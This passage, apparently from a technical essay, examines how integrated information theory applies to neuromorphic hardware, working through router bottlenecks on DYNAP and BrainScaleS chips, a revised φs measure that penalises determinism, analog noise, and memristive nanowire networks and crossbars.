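The designers of the DYNAP chips tried to avoid a single large table. *A scalable multi-core architecture with heterogeneous memory structures* (2017) describes managing spike traffic in large systems as daunting because of the circuits and memory it requires. Its design combines a hierarchy of routers with a mesh, a grid in which each router passes packets to its neighbours, and spreads the connection data across several kinds of memory. On DYNAP-SE2, the synapses alone store about 720,000 bits of addresses (1,024 neurons × 64 synapses × 11 bits).

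Storing this data locally helps because the memory can then count as part of its neuron's background. DYNAP's routers are also asynchronous, so they respond to packets as they arrive. This avoids one of the toy computer's problems, a clock that controls everything and receives nothing back. But spikes from the same core still have to pass through its encoder one at a time, and a single shared stage is enough to cause problems if every path between the neurons passes through it.

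### Two meanings of "bottleneck"

This kind of routing conflicts with the claim by Marshall and colleagues that neuromorphic architectures lack the bottlenecks of von Neumann computers. They define a bottleneck as a centralised pathway or component through which causal interactions are funnelled. By that definition, an arbiter or a shared packet register is a bottleneck. They list event-based communication among the brain-like features of neuromorphic systems but don't analyse how the events travel.

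Part of the disagreement comes from the two meanings of "bottleneck." For engineers, the von Neumann bottleneck is the limited rate at which data can move between a processor and its memory. Indiveri and Liu explain that processors are so much faster than memory that they spend most of their time idle. Putting memory next to each neuron relieves this problem. In IIT, the relevant bottleneck is a narrow causal path, and a chip can remove the memory bottleneck while still sending all its spikes through such a path.

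Frenkel and colleagues identify two departures from von Neumann design, placing memory beside processing and replacing clocked instructions with sparse events, but observe that actual neuromorphic hardware often achieves neither fully. Some designers take advantage of events arriving in sequence. Indiveri and Liu describe a digital, event-driven vision system that handles one event at a time, so each module needs only one adder. This saves circuitry but makes every event in a module depend on the same adder.

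The statement by Marshall and colleagues is therefore too broad. It is correct for the compartments of a BrainScaleS-2 neuron, which exchange current through resistors, but not for separate neurons that communicate by packets. A mixed-signal chip still differs greatly from the toy computer, whose multiplexer took part in every change of the simulated state. On the chip, voltages leak, currents add up and adaptation builds up in all the neurons at once, and only the spikes queue.

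Marshall and colleagues expect that calculating the integrated information of a neuromorphic computer will require a lot of computing power, because the shortcuts that worked for the toy computer relied on its bottlenecks. If routers are bottlenecks too, some of those shortcuts may also work for neuromorphic chips and make the planned research easier.

### Six units around a hub

A bottleneck can break up a network even when influence runs in both directions. Albantakis and colleagues analysed a network of six units in which one, A, receives input from the other five and sends output to them. Each unit is noisy, but follows its inputs about 98% of the time when they all agree. A is on and the others are off.

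The six units break up into five complexes. A and B form the one with the highest φs, and each of the other four units is a complex by itself. Six units with the same type of response, in the same state, form a single complex when they are arranged as the ring or the dense lattice described earlier, so the layout of the connections causes the break-up.

Albantakis and colleagues attribute it mainly to degeneracy, which means that many different past states could have led to the present one. A simplified version without noise shows how large this effect can be. Suppose A comes on if at least three of the other five were on, and those five all copy A. If A is now on and the others are off, A must have been off one step earlier, and at least three of the others must have been on. Sixteen of the 64 possible past states fit this description, so each has a probability of 1/16. The present state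 arises by chance a quarter of the time. The intrinsic cause information is therefore

(1/16) × log₂(1 / (1/4)) = 0.125 ibits

In a ring of six perfect copying units, only one past state fits the current one, and the value is 6 ibits. Adding two units to the ring would raise the value to 8, while adding two around the hub would lower the value there from 0.125 to about 0.03.

Unit A has only two states, so it loses track of which of its inputs were on, whereas a router's packet identifies the neuron that fired. A router for four neurons can hold five different messages, one for each neuron and one for "no spike", but four neurons can fire in 16 different combinations. For 512 neurons, there are 513 messages and 2⁵¹² combinations. The router can't convey every combination in one packet, but it can do so by sending several in a row. The six-unit network therefore shows that a hub can prevent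 a large complex, but it can't be used to estimate φs for a chip with a router.

### Four neurons and one router

Four analog neurons that all influence one another can be connected by 12 separate wires, one for each connection, or by a single router that carries all the spikes. *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network*, for example, uses the third version of integrated information theory to calculate Φ for a spiking network. A value calculated for the network alone would at best apply to the version with direct wires, because the calculation leaves out the router, which is part of the hardware.

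Assume that each neuron circuit qualifies as a macro unit, and that the time step is long enough for a spike to cross the router. The outcome then depends on the router's place in the model. The table extends to routers the rules for relaying signals that Marshall and colleagues set out in *Intrinsic units*:

| Model | Influence that remains between the neurons | φs of the four neurons |
|---|---|---|
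| Direct wires, each assigned to its sender | All 12 connections | Not calculated, could be well above zero |
| Router as separate units | Only through the router, with very little in each step | Not calculated for neurons and router together, probably low |
| Router as a component of one neuron | Between that neuron and each of the others | Not calculated, probably low |
| Router as background assigned to one neuron | From that neuron to the others only | Zero |
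| Router as unassigned background | None | Zero |

The zeros follow from the rules without a full calculation. If the router is part of the background and belongs to neuron 1, noise replaces the signals it gets from neurons 2, 3 and 4. Neuron 1 can still affect the others, but they can't affect it or each other. Influence runs only one way, which always gives a φs of zero. If the router belongs to no neuron, noise replaces all its inputs, and the four neurons are disconnected.

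If the router is instead a component of neuron 1, the other three neurons can influence neuron 1, because the router is part of the unit they are acting on. Neuron 1 can influence them too, but only through the packet that the router holds at the start of the time step. The rules do not let a component of one unit relay later signals to another unit, so neurons 2, 3 and 4 have no effect on one another within the step. This makes neuron 1 a hub, like A in the six-unit network. Neuron 1 and the router must also qualify as a unit together, and they won't if the router's circuits have a higher φs without the neuron.

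Treating the router as separate units seems the most natural choice, because it is a physical device with its own states. It would need several units, since each may have only two states, too few to store an address. But over a step of a millisecond, which suits the neurons, the router's units may not relay signals between neurons, so again only the packet present at the start of the step would count. Over a step of a few nanoseconds, every packet would count, but the neurons would barely change. At that scale, the most strongly integrated set of units might well lie in the router's logic, where requests and acknowledgements form fast feedback loops, and a complex there would contain few neurons or none.

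None of the three treatments of the router clearly leads to a large complex of neurons. Dividing the router into smaller parts and assigning each to a different neuron avoids this problem for parts that serve only one neuron, such as a request latch, but not for a register that every packet must pass through.

### Can fast routing replace wires?

A defender of neuromorphic hardware can reply that the router is much faster than the neurons. If every spike arrives within the neurons' time step, the four neurons respond as they would with separate wires. Their transition table at that time step is the same, so it is hard to see why their integrated information should differ.

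How well this reply works depends on the chip's speed. As an illustration, suppose that a single channel needs 50 nanoseconds per packet and that every neuron fires ten times per second of biological time:

| System | Spikes per second | Share of the channel's time in use |
|---|---|---|
| DYNAP-SE2, 1,024 neurons at biological speed | 10,240 | 0.05% |
| BrainScaleS-2, 512 neurons at 1,000 times biological speed | 5.1 million | 26% |
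| Neurogrid, about a million neurons at biological speed | 10.5 million | 52% |
| First-generation BrainScaleS chip, 512 neurons at 10,000 times biological speed | 51 million | 256% |

The 50-nanosecond figure is an assumption, and the larger systems have several channels because one would not be enough. But at that rate, spikes on DYNAP-SE2 would seldom have to wait. Even if all 1,024 neurons fired together, the channel would deliver their spikes in about 51 microseconds, well within one millisecond. On BrainScaleS-2, delivering spikes from all 512 neurons at once would take about 26 microseconds, which corresponds to 26 milliseconds of biological time. BrainScaleS's speed, which is useful for modelling, therefore makes it harder to treat its shared channels as separate wires.

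Under Marshall and colleagues' rules, a macro unit keeps the same parts throughout its time step, so the router can't belong to neuron 1 while it carries neuron 1's packet and to neuron 2 a moment later. This holds even for a slow chip, where such an account describes the behaviour correctly. The four neurons' transition table would match that of the direct-wire version only if the analyst ignored these rules.

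It is less clear that the rules should apply to a router in this way. If a router carries only one neuron's spike at any moment, assigning it to different neurons at different moments would arguably avoid the double counting that the rules are meant to prevent. The rules are also meant to ensure that the units of a complex combine one another's effects, rather than the background combining them. A router that forwards packets unchanged combines very little, although its arbiter does let one neuron delay another. A future version of the theory could allow parts to be reassigned within a time step without entirely abandoning either purpose. However, the same change might help a conventional computer, whose processor also serves one simulated neuron at a time, so anyone proposing it would have to justify treating a router differently from a processor.

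Another option is to use larger units. A DYNAP chip and its router could perhaps form one macro unit, and the mesh would then connect neighbouring chips without a central component. Each chip would have only two states at that grain, and it couldn't relay signals between two others within a time step. The resulting structure would reflect the grid of chips but little of the network of neurons running on them. This approach is less promising for Neurogrid's tree, because cutting a single link divides the tree in two.

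The brain also sends signals over long relays, such as the loops from the cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back. Albantakis and colleagues expect these loops to lie outside the main complex, because cutting them makes much less difference than cutting through the cortex's dense network of direct connections. Neurons that communicate only by packets have no such network alongside their relays.

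Fully parallel wiring would remove the sharing problem by giving each neuron its own output line. The amplifiers and synapses along the line would serve only that neuron, so they could be part of its background. All 12 connections in the four-neuron example would then remain. Part of BrainScaleS-2 already has this form, because its synapses lie in a grid and a user could reserve a row for each sender in a small network. However, the shared digital circuits between the neurons and the rows would still have to be removed. On the first-generation wafers, a user could in principle have given each of a few neurons a separate line, but most of each line's capacity would have gone unused.

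Parallel wires would make a large complex possible but wouldn't guarantee one. Albantakis and colleagues describe another network of six units that is integrated as a whole, with a φs of 0.15 ibits. Four of the units have a higher φs, 0.27 ibits, without the other two, so only those four form the main complex, even though to an outside observer the six behave almost as much like a single whole. A chip with a private wire for every neuron could split into smaller complexes in the same way if some of its neurons were more strongly connected than the rest.

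## Noise, determinism and the revised measure

Under the 2023 formulas, reliability raises φs. The fewer mistakes two neurons make when they copy each other, the higher their φs, up to 2 ibits if they make none. Mayner and colleagues released a revised measure in October 2025 and published it in April 2026. Under this measure, a system that never makes mistakes has a φs of zero. Analog chips can't avoid noise, while engineers design digital chips to suppress it, but the revision gives analog chips much less of an advantage than this difference suggests.

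### A limit on reliable systems

Mayner and colleagues start from a single unit that always keeps its present state. An experimenter can switch it on and off and conclude that it copies itself. Left alone, though, a unit that is on stays on forever. They argue that such a unit can't make a difference to itself, because from its own perspective nothing else could have happened. A system must therefore leave itself alternatives as well as making one of them more likely. Their measure of the alternatives is intrinsic differentiation:

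intrinsic differentiation = −log₂ P(s′ | s)

Here s is the current state and s′ is the effect state that the system specifies. The value is zero if s′ is certain to follow and 1 ibit if it has a 50% chance. The cause side uses the probability of the specified cause in the same way. φs now cannot exceed the smaller of these two values. The search for the minimum partition is unchanged.

For a unit that keeps its state with probability p, the revised φs is the smaller of p log₂(2p), which rises with p, and −log₂ p, which falls. The two are equal at p = 0.744, where φs reaches its maximum of 0.427 ibits. A unit that keeps its state 99% of the time has a φs of about 0.014 ibits.

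The revision also affects which grain has the highest φs. Mayner and colleagues reanalysed the two-part network from *Intrinsic units*, in which each part comes on reliably only if both were on. They varied p, the chance that a part comes on by accident, and found that the combined unit has a higher φs than the separate parts only if p is above 0.096. At the original p = 0.05, the new limit cuts the combined unit's φs from 0.788 ibits to about 0.004, just below that of the separate parts, because the unit almost always stays off and so has almost no alternative. Combining parts often removes noise, and although this used to favour larger units, it can now count against them. An analog neuron made of many noisy transistors is one such larger unit.

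### The copying neurons again

For two neurons that copy each other correctly with probability p, φs is now the smaller of 2p² log₂(2p), the loss from the minimum partition, and −2 log₂ p, the new limit:

| p | Loss from the minimum partition | Limit | Revised φs | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.19 | 1.47 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.92 |
| 0.9 | 1.37 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.05 |
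| 0.99 | 1.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 3.90 |
| 1 − 10⁻¹² | 2.00 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 4.00 |

The revised φs peaks at about 0.75 ibits, when each neuron makes a mistake about 23% of the time. If a digital gate is assumed to have an error rate of one in a trillion, a digital pair's φs is about a hundred billion times lower than that of a pair with p = 0.9. This difference is the reason to think the revision favours noisy analog circuits.

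However, a complex only needs a higher φs than competing systems, and the theory sets no minimum above zero. In the table, Φ, which measures the amount of consciousness, rises with reliability because Mayner and colleagues revised only φs. The nearly perfectly reliable pair has about twice the Φ of the pair with the highest φs. Extending the limit to distinctions could remove this mismatch, but the published revision doesn't do so.

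Large systems also don't need noisy parts, because the limit depends on the probability of the whole next state, and small uncertainties in many units add up. Tanabe proves that as a ring of copying units grows, the best reliability for each unit approaches 100%, while φs at that reliability approaches 1 ibit. His formula gives a best error rate of 23% for two units, 6% for ten and about 0.14% for 512, the number of neuron circuits on a BrainScaleS-2 chip. Too much noise can break up a complex. When Mayner and colleagues made the units of a six-unit complex less reliable, it eventually split into pairs, and the new limit did not contribute to the split.

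### Larger sets gain more

Because uncertainty adds up, the limit is usually looser for a large set than for the smaller sets inside it. This can change where the borders of complexes lie. The earlier on/off model of two joined BrainScaleS-2 compartments gives a simple example:

| Coupling | Pair, 2023 formula | Each alone, 2023 formula | Pair, revised | Each alone, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
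| Strong | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Weak | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

Under the earlier measure, the compartments formed two separate complexes when coupling was weak. Under the revised measure, the pair is the complex in both cases, because each compartment alone can have at most 0.15 ibits. Even weaker coupling would separate them again.

The effect could be stronger in digital circuits. Suppose that, before the limit is applied, a tightly connected group of five gates has a φs of 2 ibits and a looser set of 50 gates that contains it has 0.1. With an error rate of one in a trillion per gate, the limits are about 7 × 10⁻¹² for the group and 7 × 10⁻¹¹ for the larger set, so the larger set now has the higher φs. For nearly deterministic machines, the revision weakens Tononi and Koch's argument that small clusters of gates would break up a computer, although a set without return connections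 still has a φs of zero.

### Noise and mismatch on real chips

Engineers call the manufacturing irregularities of analog neurons fixed-pattern noise, although the irregularities add no uncertainty. A threshold that is 5 millivolts too high changes a neuron's transition table without making it noisier. *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023) describes a one-time calibration that reduces the differences between neurons in the first-generation BrainScaleS system. The calibration works because these differences do not change over time.

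Other variation changes over time. *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018) lists thermal noise, crosstalk between circuits and the limited stability of the cells that store analog settings as sources. It also reports two runs of the same experiment on a BrainScaleS-2 prototype, with the same input spikes and parameters and no reconfiguration of the chip between them. In the second run, the neuron's voltage followed a different course, and its spike timing and firing rate changed.

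*Beyond Noise* (2026) compares neurons' fixed irregularities with their noise over 100 matrix multiplications on BrainScaleS-2. Each neuron's average error reflects its fixed irregularities, and the spread of its errors reflects noise. For many neurons, the spread was larger than the average error. But every run used a new matrix and a new input, so some of the spread may come from the changing task instead of chance. These neurons also returned graded values, so even a small disturbance shows up in the results. IIT treats a neuron as either on or off, so a disturbance matters only if it pushes the voltage across the threshold between those states.

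Variation between trials also differs from uncertainty within a time step. *DelGrad* (2024), a method for training networks on analog hardware, treats trial-to-trial variability as neuron parameters that drift over comparatively long periods. Its simulations add a random offset to every neuron's threshold for each batch of inputs. If thresholds do drift this slowly, they stay almost the same for many steps, and including the drifting storage cell in the causal model would make much of the apparent randomness predictable. Crosstalk is likewise an influence from another circuit, and it can violate conditional independence if it reaches two neurons at once. Of the three sources, thermal noise most plausibly adds new uncertainty at every step.

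The argument that DYNAP and Neurogrid are noisier than BrainScaleS is based on circuit design, not comparable measurements. Indiveri and Liu note that the BrainScaleS engineers chose larger currents for precision. DYNAP and Neurogrid use smaller currents, so their neurons would be expected to vary more from trial to trial. Part of that extra variation would be mismatch, which doesn't support the argument for more noise.

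Thermal noise alone is very small compared with a neuron's threshold. Its standard deviation on a capacitor is √(kT/C), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and C is the capacitance. For the 2.47-picofarad membrane capacitor of BrainScaleS-2, this is about 0.04 millivolts at room temperature, while the threshold in the earlier example was 300 millivolts above rest. Even if the amplifiers and other circuits made the noise a hundred times larger, the threshold would be more than 70 standard deviations above rest. If the noise is Gaussian, a resting neuron is far less likely to fire by accident than the digital gate in the table is to make an error.

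Noise can decide whether a neuron fires only when its voltage is already close to threshold, but a few such neurons may be enough to matter for the whole network. If five neurons each have an 80% chance of entering their most likely state, they raise the network's limit by 1.6 ibits, however predictable the others are. The effect of analog noise therefore depends on the network's activity at that moment as well as on the type of chip.

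### Uncertainty without physical noise

Mayner and colleagues distinguish intrinsic differentiation from physical randomness. They write that at larger grains, a system can have many alternatives even if its smallest parts are nearly deterministic. These alternatives can arise because the surroundings fluctuate during a long time step, or because the calculation averages over the many detailed states that can lie behind one state of a macro unit, and digital machines also have surroundings and macro states.

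Marshall and colleagues hold the surroundings in their current state, so the surroundings add no uncertainty to the effect side over the smallest time step, however erratic they look from inside the system. They can add uncertainty only over several steps.

Digital hardware can also give a network unpredictable surroundings. *Stochasticity from function* (2018) describes small spiking networks that use one another's spikes as the random input they need. On BrainScaleS, an ensemble of 15 four-neuron networks worked without external noise and performed only slightly worse than separate networks that received random spikes from a conventional computer. The principle also works in simulation, because the other networks' spikes act as noise for each network whether or not anything in the hardware is random.

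A two-gate digital counter shows the effect of grouping. At every step, the first gate copies the second's previous state, and the second takes the opposite of the first's. Without errors, the pair cycles through four states: both off, only the second on, both on, only the first on. Treated as separate units with an error rate of one in a trillion, the gates together have a φs of about 3 × 10⁻¹². Neither gate has any φs alone, so the pair qualifies as a macro unit.

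Now suppose this macro unit counts as on only when both gates are on. Three detailed states then count as off, and exactly one of them leads to on. Since the theory gives all three equal weight, an "off" unit appears to have a one in three chance of coming on next. Its differentiation is no longer close to zero, and the published formulas give it a φs of about 0.16 ibits. That is tens of billions of times higher than for the separate gates, without any more physical noise. (When the unit is on, its next state is almost certain, and φs is tiny again.)

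The same grouping fails if the gates never make errors, because a macro unit's parts must have a φs above zero as a small system, and perfectly deterministic parts have a φs of zero. The highest φs available to the counter in an "off" state therefore jumps from zero to at least 0.16 as soon as the error rate is above zero. Under these rules, whether a machine is exactly deterministic matters much more than how noisy it is.

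No physical chip is exactly deterministic, unlike an idealised logic gate. *Only what exists can cause* (2022), an essay on free will by Tononi, Koch and others, holds that the smallest units of any physical system must have some fundamental indeterminism. Mayner and colleagues suggest quantum mechanics as a source, but acknowledge that physicists still debate its interpretation. If quantum events provide this indeterminism, they do so in the transistors of both laptops and analog neurons.

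### What happens to the computer comparison

The free will essay relies on the contrast between the four-unit target and the 117-unit computer, which are both networks of logic gates. It also requires some indeterminism, which is hard to reconcile with that contrast under the revised formula.

If the target's gates never make errors, its next state is certain. Its intrinsic differentiation is then zero, so its φs is zero and it is not a complex. The same applies to every set of gates in the computer, so its 24 small complexes disappear too. Neither system then has a Φ to compare, and the contrast between one complex and 24 is lost. The three deterministic tollbooth systems that Albantakis and colleagues used to separate function from structure lose their complexes in the same way.

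Adding rare errors to both networks would restore much of the comparison. At one error in a trillion, the limit for the four-unit target is about 6 × 10⁻¹² ibits. The target could again be a complex, and its Φ would be close to the original value because the revision doesn't change that part of the calculation. The whole computer would still have a φs of zero, because noise can't create the missing return connection to the clock.

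The computer's division into small complexes is less certain to hold under the revised measure. Larger sets of gates that previously had lower Φ than small, tight clusters could now have higher Φ because of their size, which might change both the number of complexes and their highest Φ. Researchers would also have to match the error rates of the two machines. The computer needs eight updates and many more gates to simulate each transition, so with equally reliable gates it would make errors more often than its target.

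Findlay and colleagues' main conclusion is that two systems can have the same function without having the same cause–effect structure. This probably still holds, because it depends mainly on how the gates are connected. But the published figures for the computer's fragments need recalculating before anyone uses them as a baseline for a neuromorphic chip.

### Verified chips

Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *The case for neurons*, give a different reason to separate analog from digital hardware. They assume that consciousness is "dynamically relevant", meaning that a conscious system changes over time differently from how a theory without consciousness would predict. Manufacturers test both processor designs and finished chips to ensure that they follow a computational specification, and exclude or suppress any deviation. Kleiner and Ludwig prove that, under these assumptions, AI systems on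 such processors can't be conscious. They deny that this rules out deterministic systems in general, because the proof depends on the design forcing the chip to follow a specification in which consciousness plays no part. They also doubt that the random errors left after testing would allow consciousness enough influence. The premise seems not to hold for analog neurons, since engineers calibrate them to approximate a model and accept the remaining variation, but it still holds for the digital routers and plasticity processors on the same chips. Even if the theorem doesn't apply to an analog chip, that is no evidence that the chip is conscious. The argument also fits awkwardly with IIT, whose mathematics takes a system's physical behaviour as given and adds nothing to it. Kleiner and Ludwig regard this as a flaw in the formulas, because they think the theory's metaphysics implies that experience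 affects behaviour.

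## Memristive networks coupled by shared currents

On mixed-signal chips, neurons influence one another mostly through shared digital circuits. Memristors in a network can interact without spikes or routers because they divide a single voltage among themselves, so a change in one alters the voltage across the others. This makes memristive networks a natural place to look for a large complex. However, nobody appears to have published a calculation of φs or Φ for such a network, so the case for a large complex rests on circuit theory, small models and experiments done for other purposes.

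### Two memristors and a battery

A memristor's conductance depends on its electrical history. Caravelli, Milano and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Organising Memristive Networks as Physical Learning Systems*, give a general description that comes down to two equations:

I = G(w) × V

dw/dt = F(w, V)

The first equation is Ohm's law, with a conductance G that depends on an internal state w. The second gives the rate at which w changes under the voltage V. In one common type of memristor, w describes a silver filament inside a thin insulating layer. A voltage drives silver ions into the layer, where they form the conducting filament, which dissolves once the voltage is gone. A memristor is a plausible unit for IIT because w persists for a while and an experimenter could in principle set it.

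If two memristors are in series across 1 volt, the same current has to pass through both, and the poorer conductor takes the larger share of the voltage:

V₁ = G₂ / (G₁ + G₂)

With both conductances at 1, each memristor receives 0.5 volts. If G₂ rises to 4, V₁ rises to 0.8 volts, and w₁ begins to change at a different rate. A change in G₁ affects the second memristor in the same way.

In parallel across an ideal battery, each memristor receives the full volt whatever the other does. A source that fixes the current instead of the voltage reverses both results:

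| Circuit (G₁ = 1) | V₁ if G₂ = 1 | V₁ if G₂ = 4 | Coupled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series, fixed voltage of 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Parallel, fixed voltage of 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Series, fixed current of 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Parallel, fixed current of 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Yes |

Real batteries have some internal resistance, which slightly couples two memristors wired in parallel. If the battery's internal conductance is 100, raising G₂ from 1 to 4 lowers the shared voltage from 0.98 to 0.95 volts. With the battery disconnected, no arrangement couples the memristors, because there is no voltage to divide. Whether they interact therefore depends on the wiring and the power source, not the material.

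A crude on/off model gives a rough estimate of φs for the series pair. Suppose each memristor has a conductance of either 1 or 4, and its chance of having the higher value at the next step is 0.9 if it receives 0.8 volts, 0.5 if it receives 0.5 volts and 0.1 if it receives 0.2 volts. When one is low and the other high, the calculation matches the one for two strongly coupled compartments of a BrainScaleS-2 neuron. The pair is the complex, with a φs of 0.45 ibits under the 2023 formulas and 0.30 under the revised measure. In the parallel circuit with an ideal battery, the pair's φs is zero.

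### Mats of silver wire

Engineers can build memristive networks without designing the wiring. In *Self-organized Criticality in Neuromorphic Nanowire Networks With Tunable and Local Dynamics*, Michieletti, Pilati and colleagues (2025) put a drop of liquid containing silver wires onto an insulating plate about a centimetre across. The wires were 20 to 50 micrometres long and about 115 nanometres thick, and each had a polymer coating 1 to 2 nanometres thick. The wires settled in a random tangle, and each point where two crossed could act as a memristor.

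Such a mat contains the series and parallel arrangements many times over. When one junction switches, the voltages across other junctions shift, and some of those junctions may switch too. Michieletti and colleagues looked for such cascades in two mats under a constant 0.1 volts. They measured conductance in units of G₀, about 77 microsiemens, which is roughly the conductance of a contact one atom wide. The first mat had an average conductance of 0.22 G₀ and produced bursts of switching of widely varying sizes. Each event led to an average of 0.998 further events. The second mat, made from a more concentrated liquid, had a conductance of 73.38 G₀ and hardly switched.

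They give two reasons why the second mat is quiet. Strong currents thicken the filaments, which makes them stable. When a junction does switch, the change spreads across many parallel paths, so it has little effect on any single neighbour. In IIT's terms, a mat with more connections may therefore be less integrated than one with fewer.

The researchers then used 16 electrodes on another mat to study how its regions interacted. They set the mat to three conductances in turn and counted the pairs of electrodes whose voltage difference showed the statistical signs of such cascades. The count was highest at the middle conductance, 0.81 G₀, and lower at 0.4 and 1.81 G₀. Because the researchers recorded these correlations without setting junctions one by one, the results don't measure φs. But circuit theory explains how one junction affects another, which makes a causal reading more plausible here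 than for an unexplained correlation.

Cascades are not universal. Milano, Michieletti and colleagues (2025), in *Self-organizing neuromorphic nanowire networks as stochastic dynamical systems*, held a similar mat at 3.6 volts for more than 15,000 seconds and recorded a sudden jump in its conductance about every 12 seconds. The jumps came at random, and one did not make the next more likely. They also applied voltages from 0.1 to 6.6 volts for ten hours each, and found that the mat settled at a conductance that depended on the voltage. An equation with a single variable reproduced most of this behaviour:

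change in g = pull towards the steady value + noise + jumps

Here g is the conductance of the whole mat on a scale from 0 to 1. The equation is useful for engineering, but it treats the mat as a single unit, which cannot be partitioned. Thousands of interacting junctions and a single noisy component could produce much the same curve, so a recording from two electrodes is weak evidence about integration. Caravelli and colleagues report that descriptions based on the average junction work well when all junctions relax smoothly, but fail near a transition between low and high conductance, where feedback between junctions is strong. Those transitions are a more promising place to look for a high φs.

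The mats also have some memory. In a simulation of 500 wires and 9,905 junctions, *Autonomous Chaotic Time Series Prediction using Physical Neuromorphic Networks* (2026) shows the conductance fading over about 0.4 seconds after the input drops. An earlier experiment, *Neuromorphic learning, working memory, and metaplasticity in nanowire networks*, used a version of the n-back task, in which a person has to recall the item shown n steps earlier. With feedback from outside equipment, a physical network retained information from at least seven steps back. This does not by itself show that the network integrates information, because a row of unconnected capacitors could also hold seven items.

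Many junctions in a nanowire network may not be memristors. In *Thermal tuning of dynamic response in Ag-based nanowire networks*, Díaz Schneider, Gomez and colleagues (2025) worked with about 2,500 wires per square millimetre, each about 70 micrometres long. They cite an earlier estimate that 96% of the junctions in such a dense, untreated network are plain metal contacts. These contacts carry most of the current and mask the effect of the other junctions, so the network behaves like an ordinary resistor. Warming the network to 60°C while applying an alternating signal removed enough of the metal contacts to change its response completely, and a steady voltage of about 1 volt restored them. A metal contact that never changes has no state to set, so it would be part of the background rather than a unit. Counting junctions in a microscope image can therefore greatly overestimate the number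 of units.

The set of units can also change during use. According to Caravelli and colleagues, a large current can burn through a wire, and silver can later bridge the gap, forming a memristor where there had been only wire. A transition table made before the break would no longer describe the mat.

### Crossbars

Most memristors intended for AI hardware are in crossbars, which are regular grids of horizontal and vertical wires with a memristor at each crossing. A crossbar multiplies a list of numbers by a table of numbers. The input numbers are voltages on the rows, the table is stored as conductances, and the output is the current from each column:

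I_j = G_1j × V_1 + G_2j × V_2 + …

With row voltages of 0.2 and 0.1 volts and conductances of 3 and 5 millisiemens, the column delivers 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.1 milliamperes. The circuit multiplies and adds in one step, which saves a great deal of energy.

For this to work, the surrounding circuits hold the rows at their input voltages and the columns at zero, so the voltage across each memristor does not depend on the others, as in the parallel circuit. The input voltages are too low to change the conductances during a calculation. Influence runs only from the rows to the columns, so a crossbar used this way has a φs of zero as a whole, though a single memristor that keeps its own state may have a little on its own. Milano, Pilati and colleagues, in *Memristance and transmemristance in multiterminal memristive systems*, likewise distinguish crossbars from networks whose behaviour arises from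 the interaction of many memristors.

If the columns were left unconnected, current could flow back through them into other rows, and the same array would be coupled. Designers treat these stray currents as errors and try to prevent them. Feeding a crossbar's outputs back to its inputs also closes the loop, but the return path usually runs through converters and a digital processor, which brings back the problem of shared circuits.

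### Junctions as units, and the wires between them

Someone calculating φs for a mat has to choose its units, such as the junctions or the wire voltages. *Intrinsic Neuro-Synaptic Spiking Dynamics and Resonance in Memristive Networks* (2026) follows the usual modelling practice, in which only the junctions have dynamics of their own. At each time step, the program solves for all the wire voltages together using the present conductances, then uses those voltages to update the conductances.

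Wire voltages make poor units because they break conditional independence. In the series circuit, V₁ and V₂ always add up to 1, so they can never both exceed 0.5, even if each often does so separately. An experimenter also can't set one wire's voltage without immediately changing its neighbours' voltages. Filaments are better units because, given the present conductances, each one grows or shrinks according to its own voltage and its own random ion movements, at least over a time step too short for one junction's switching to trigger another's.

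This choice suits nanowires but not every memristive material. In the model in *Nanoparticle Networks for Neuromorphic Computing* (2026), capacitors and tunnelling contacts connect each metal particle to its neighbours. Each particle can hold charge for a time, so its charge could be a unit's state. Even nanowire models differ in how they represent a wire. *Characterizing Memristive Nanowire Network Models via a Unified Computational Framework* (2025) compares a version that ignores the resistance inside the wires with one that includes it, which allows the voltage to vary along a single wire.

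The wires raise a harder problem for IIT. In the simulation with 500 wires and 9,905 junctions, each wire touches about 40 junctions on average. The model gives wires no state, but a real wire stores a little charge, so at a fine enough grain it is a physical part that relays influence between its junctions. Under the rules for macro units, a background relay can belong to only one unit, and noise replaces what other units send through it. If this applies to wires, so does the objection to routers, and the calculation leaves out most of the coupling in the mat.

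Whether a mat can form a large complex may depend on how the theory treats a piece of wire. Speed alone is not enough to show that the charge on a wire has no independent role at the filaments' time scale. The charge settles long before any filament responds, but a fast router also clears its packets long before the neurons respond. A better argument is that a wire carries the influence of all its junctions at once, whereas a router handles them one at a time and has to store each address. However, the published rules refer to parts and do not distinguish between these cases.

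### One dominant path

When voltage first switches a mat on, the current often concentrates in a few highly conducting paths between the two electrodes. *Ergodicity, lack thereof, and the performance of reservoir computing with memristive networks* (2023) describes this as a "winner-takes-all" regime. In the extreme case there is only one path, and every junction on it carries the same current.

The junctions in such a path are strongly coupled. Suppose the path has ten junctions, each with a resistance of 1, and 1 volt is applied across it. The voltage across each junction is 0.1 volts. If the resistance of one junction rises to 10, its voltage rises to 0.53 volts and the voltage across each of the other nine drops to 0.053 volts, however far they are from it.

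However, the junctions on the path receive much the same input. Each responds to its own state and to the total resistance of the others, regardless of which of the others changed. Ten on/off junctions have 1,024 possible states but only 11 possible values of total resistance. This resembles the six-unit network in which the state of a central unit didn't preserve which of its inputs were on. Many past states lead to the same present state, so the path's present state specifies its cause poorly. Different subsets of junctions would also have similar effects, which makes a rich structure with a high Φ unlikely.

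Once the path has settled, it loses integration as well. Thick filaments stay in place over a wide range of voltages, so replacing one junction's influence with noise hardly changes what the others do next. Junctions off the path receive almost no voltage and stay off regardless. The revised measure restricts integration further, because a path that will almost certainly stay as it is has few alternative states. In Michieletti and colleagues' two-electrode experiments, the electrodes were about 7 millimetres apart and no wire was longer than 50 micrometres, so a path needed at least 140 wires. If each of 140 junctions has a 99.99% chance of entering its most likely state, the limit on φs is about 0.02 ibits. The same reliability across all 9,905 junctions in the simulated mat would give a limit of 1.4 ibits.

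A mat with several competing paths, none of them settled, seems a better candidate. The mat at 0.22 G₀ may have been like this, but the one at 73.38 G₀ was not. This can't be tested on a full mat, because 9,905 on/off junctions have about 10²⁹⁸² joint states. It could be tested by simulating six or eight junctions, with one path in some runs and several in others.

### Useless circuits with enormous scores

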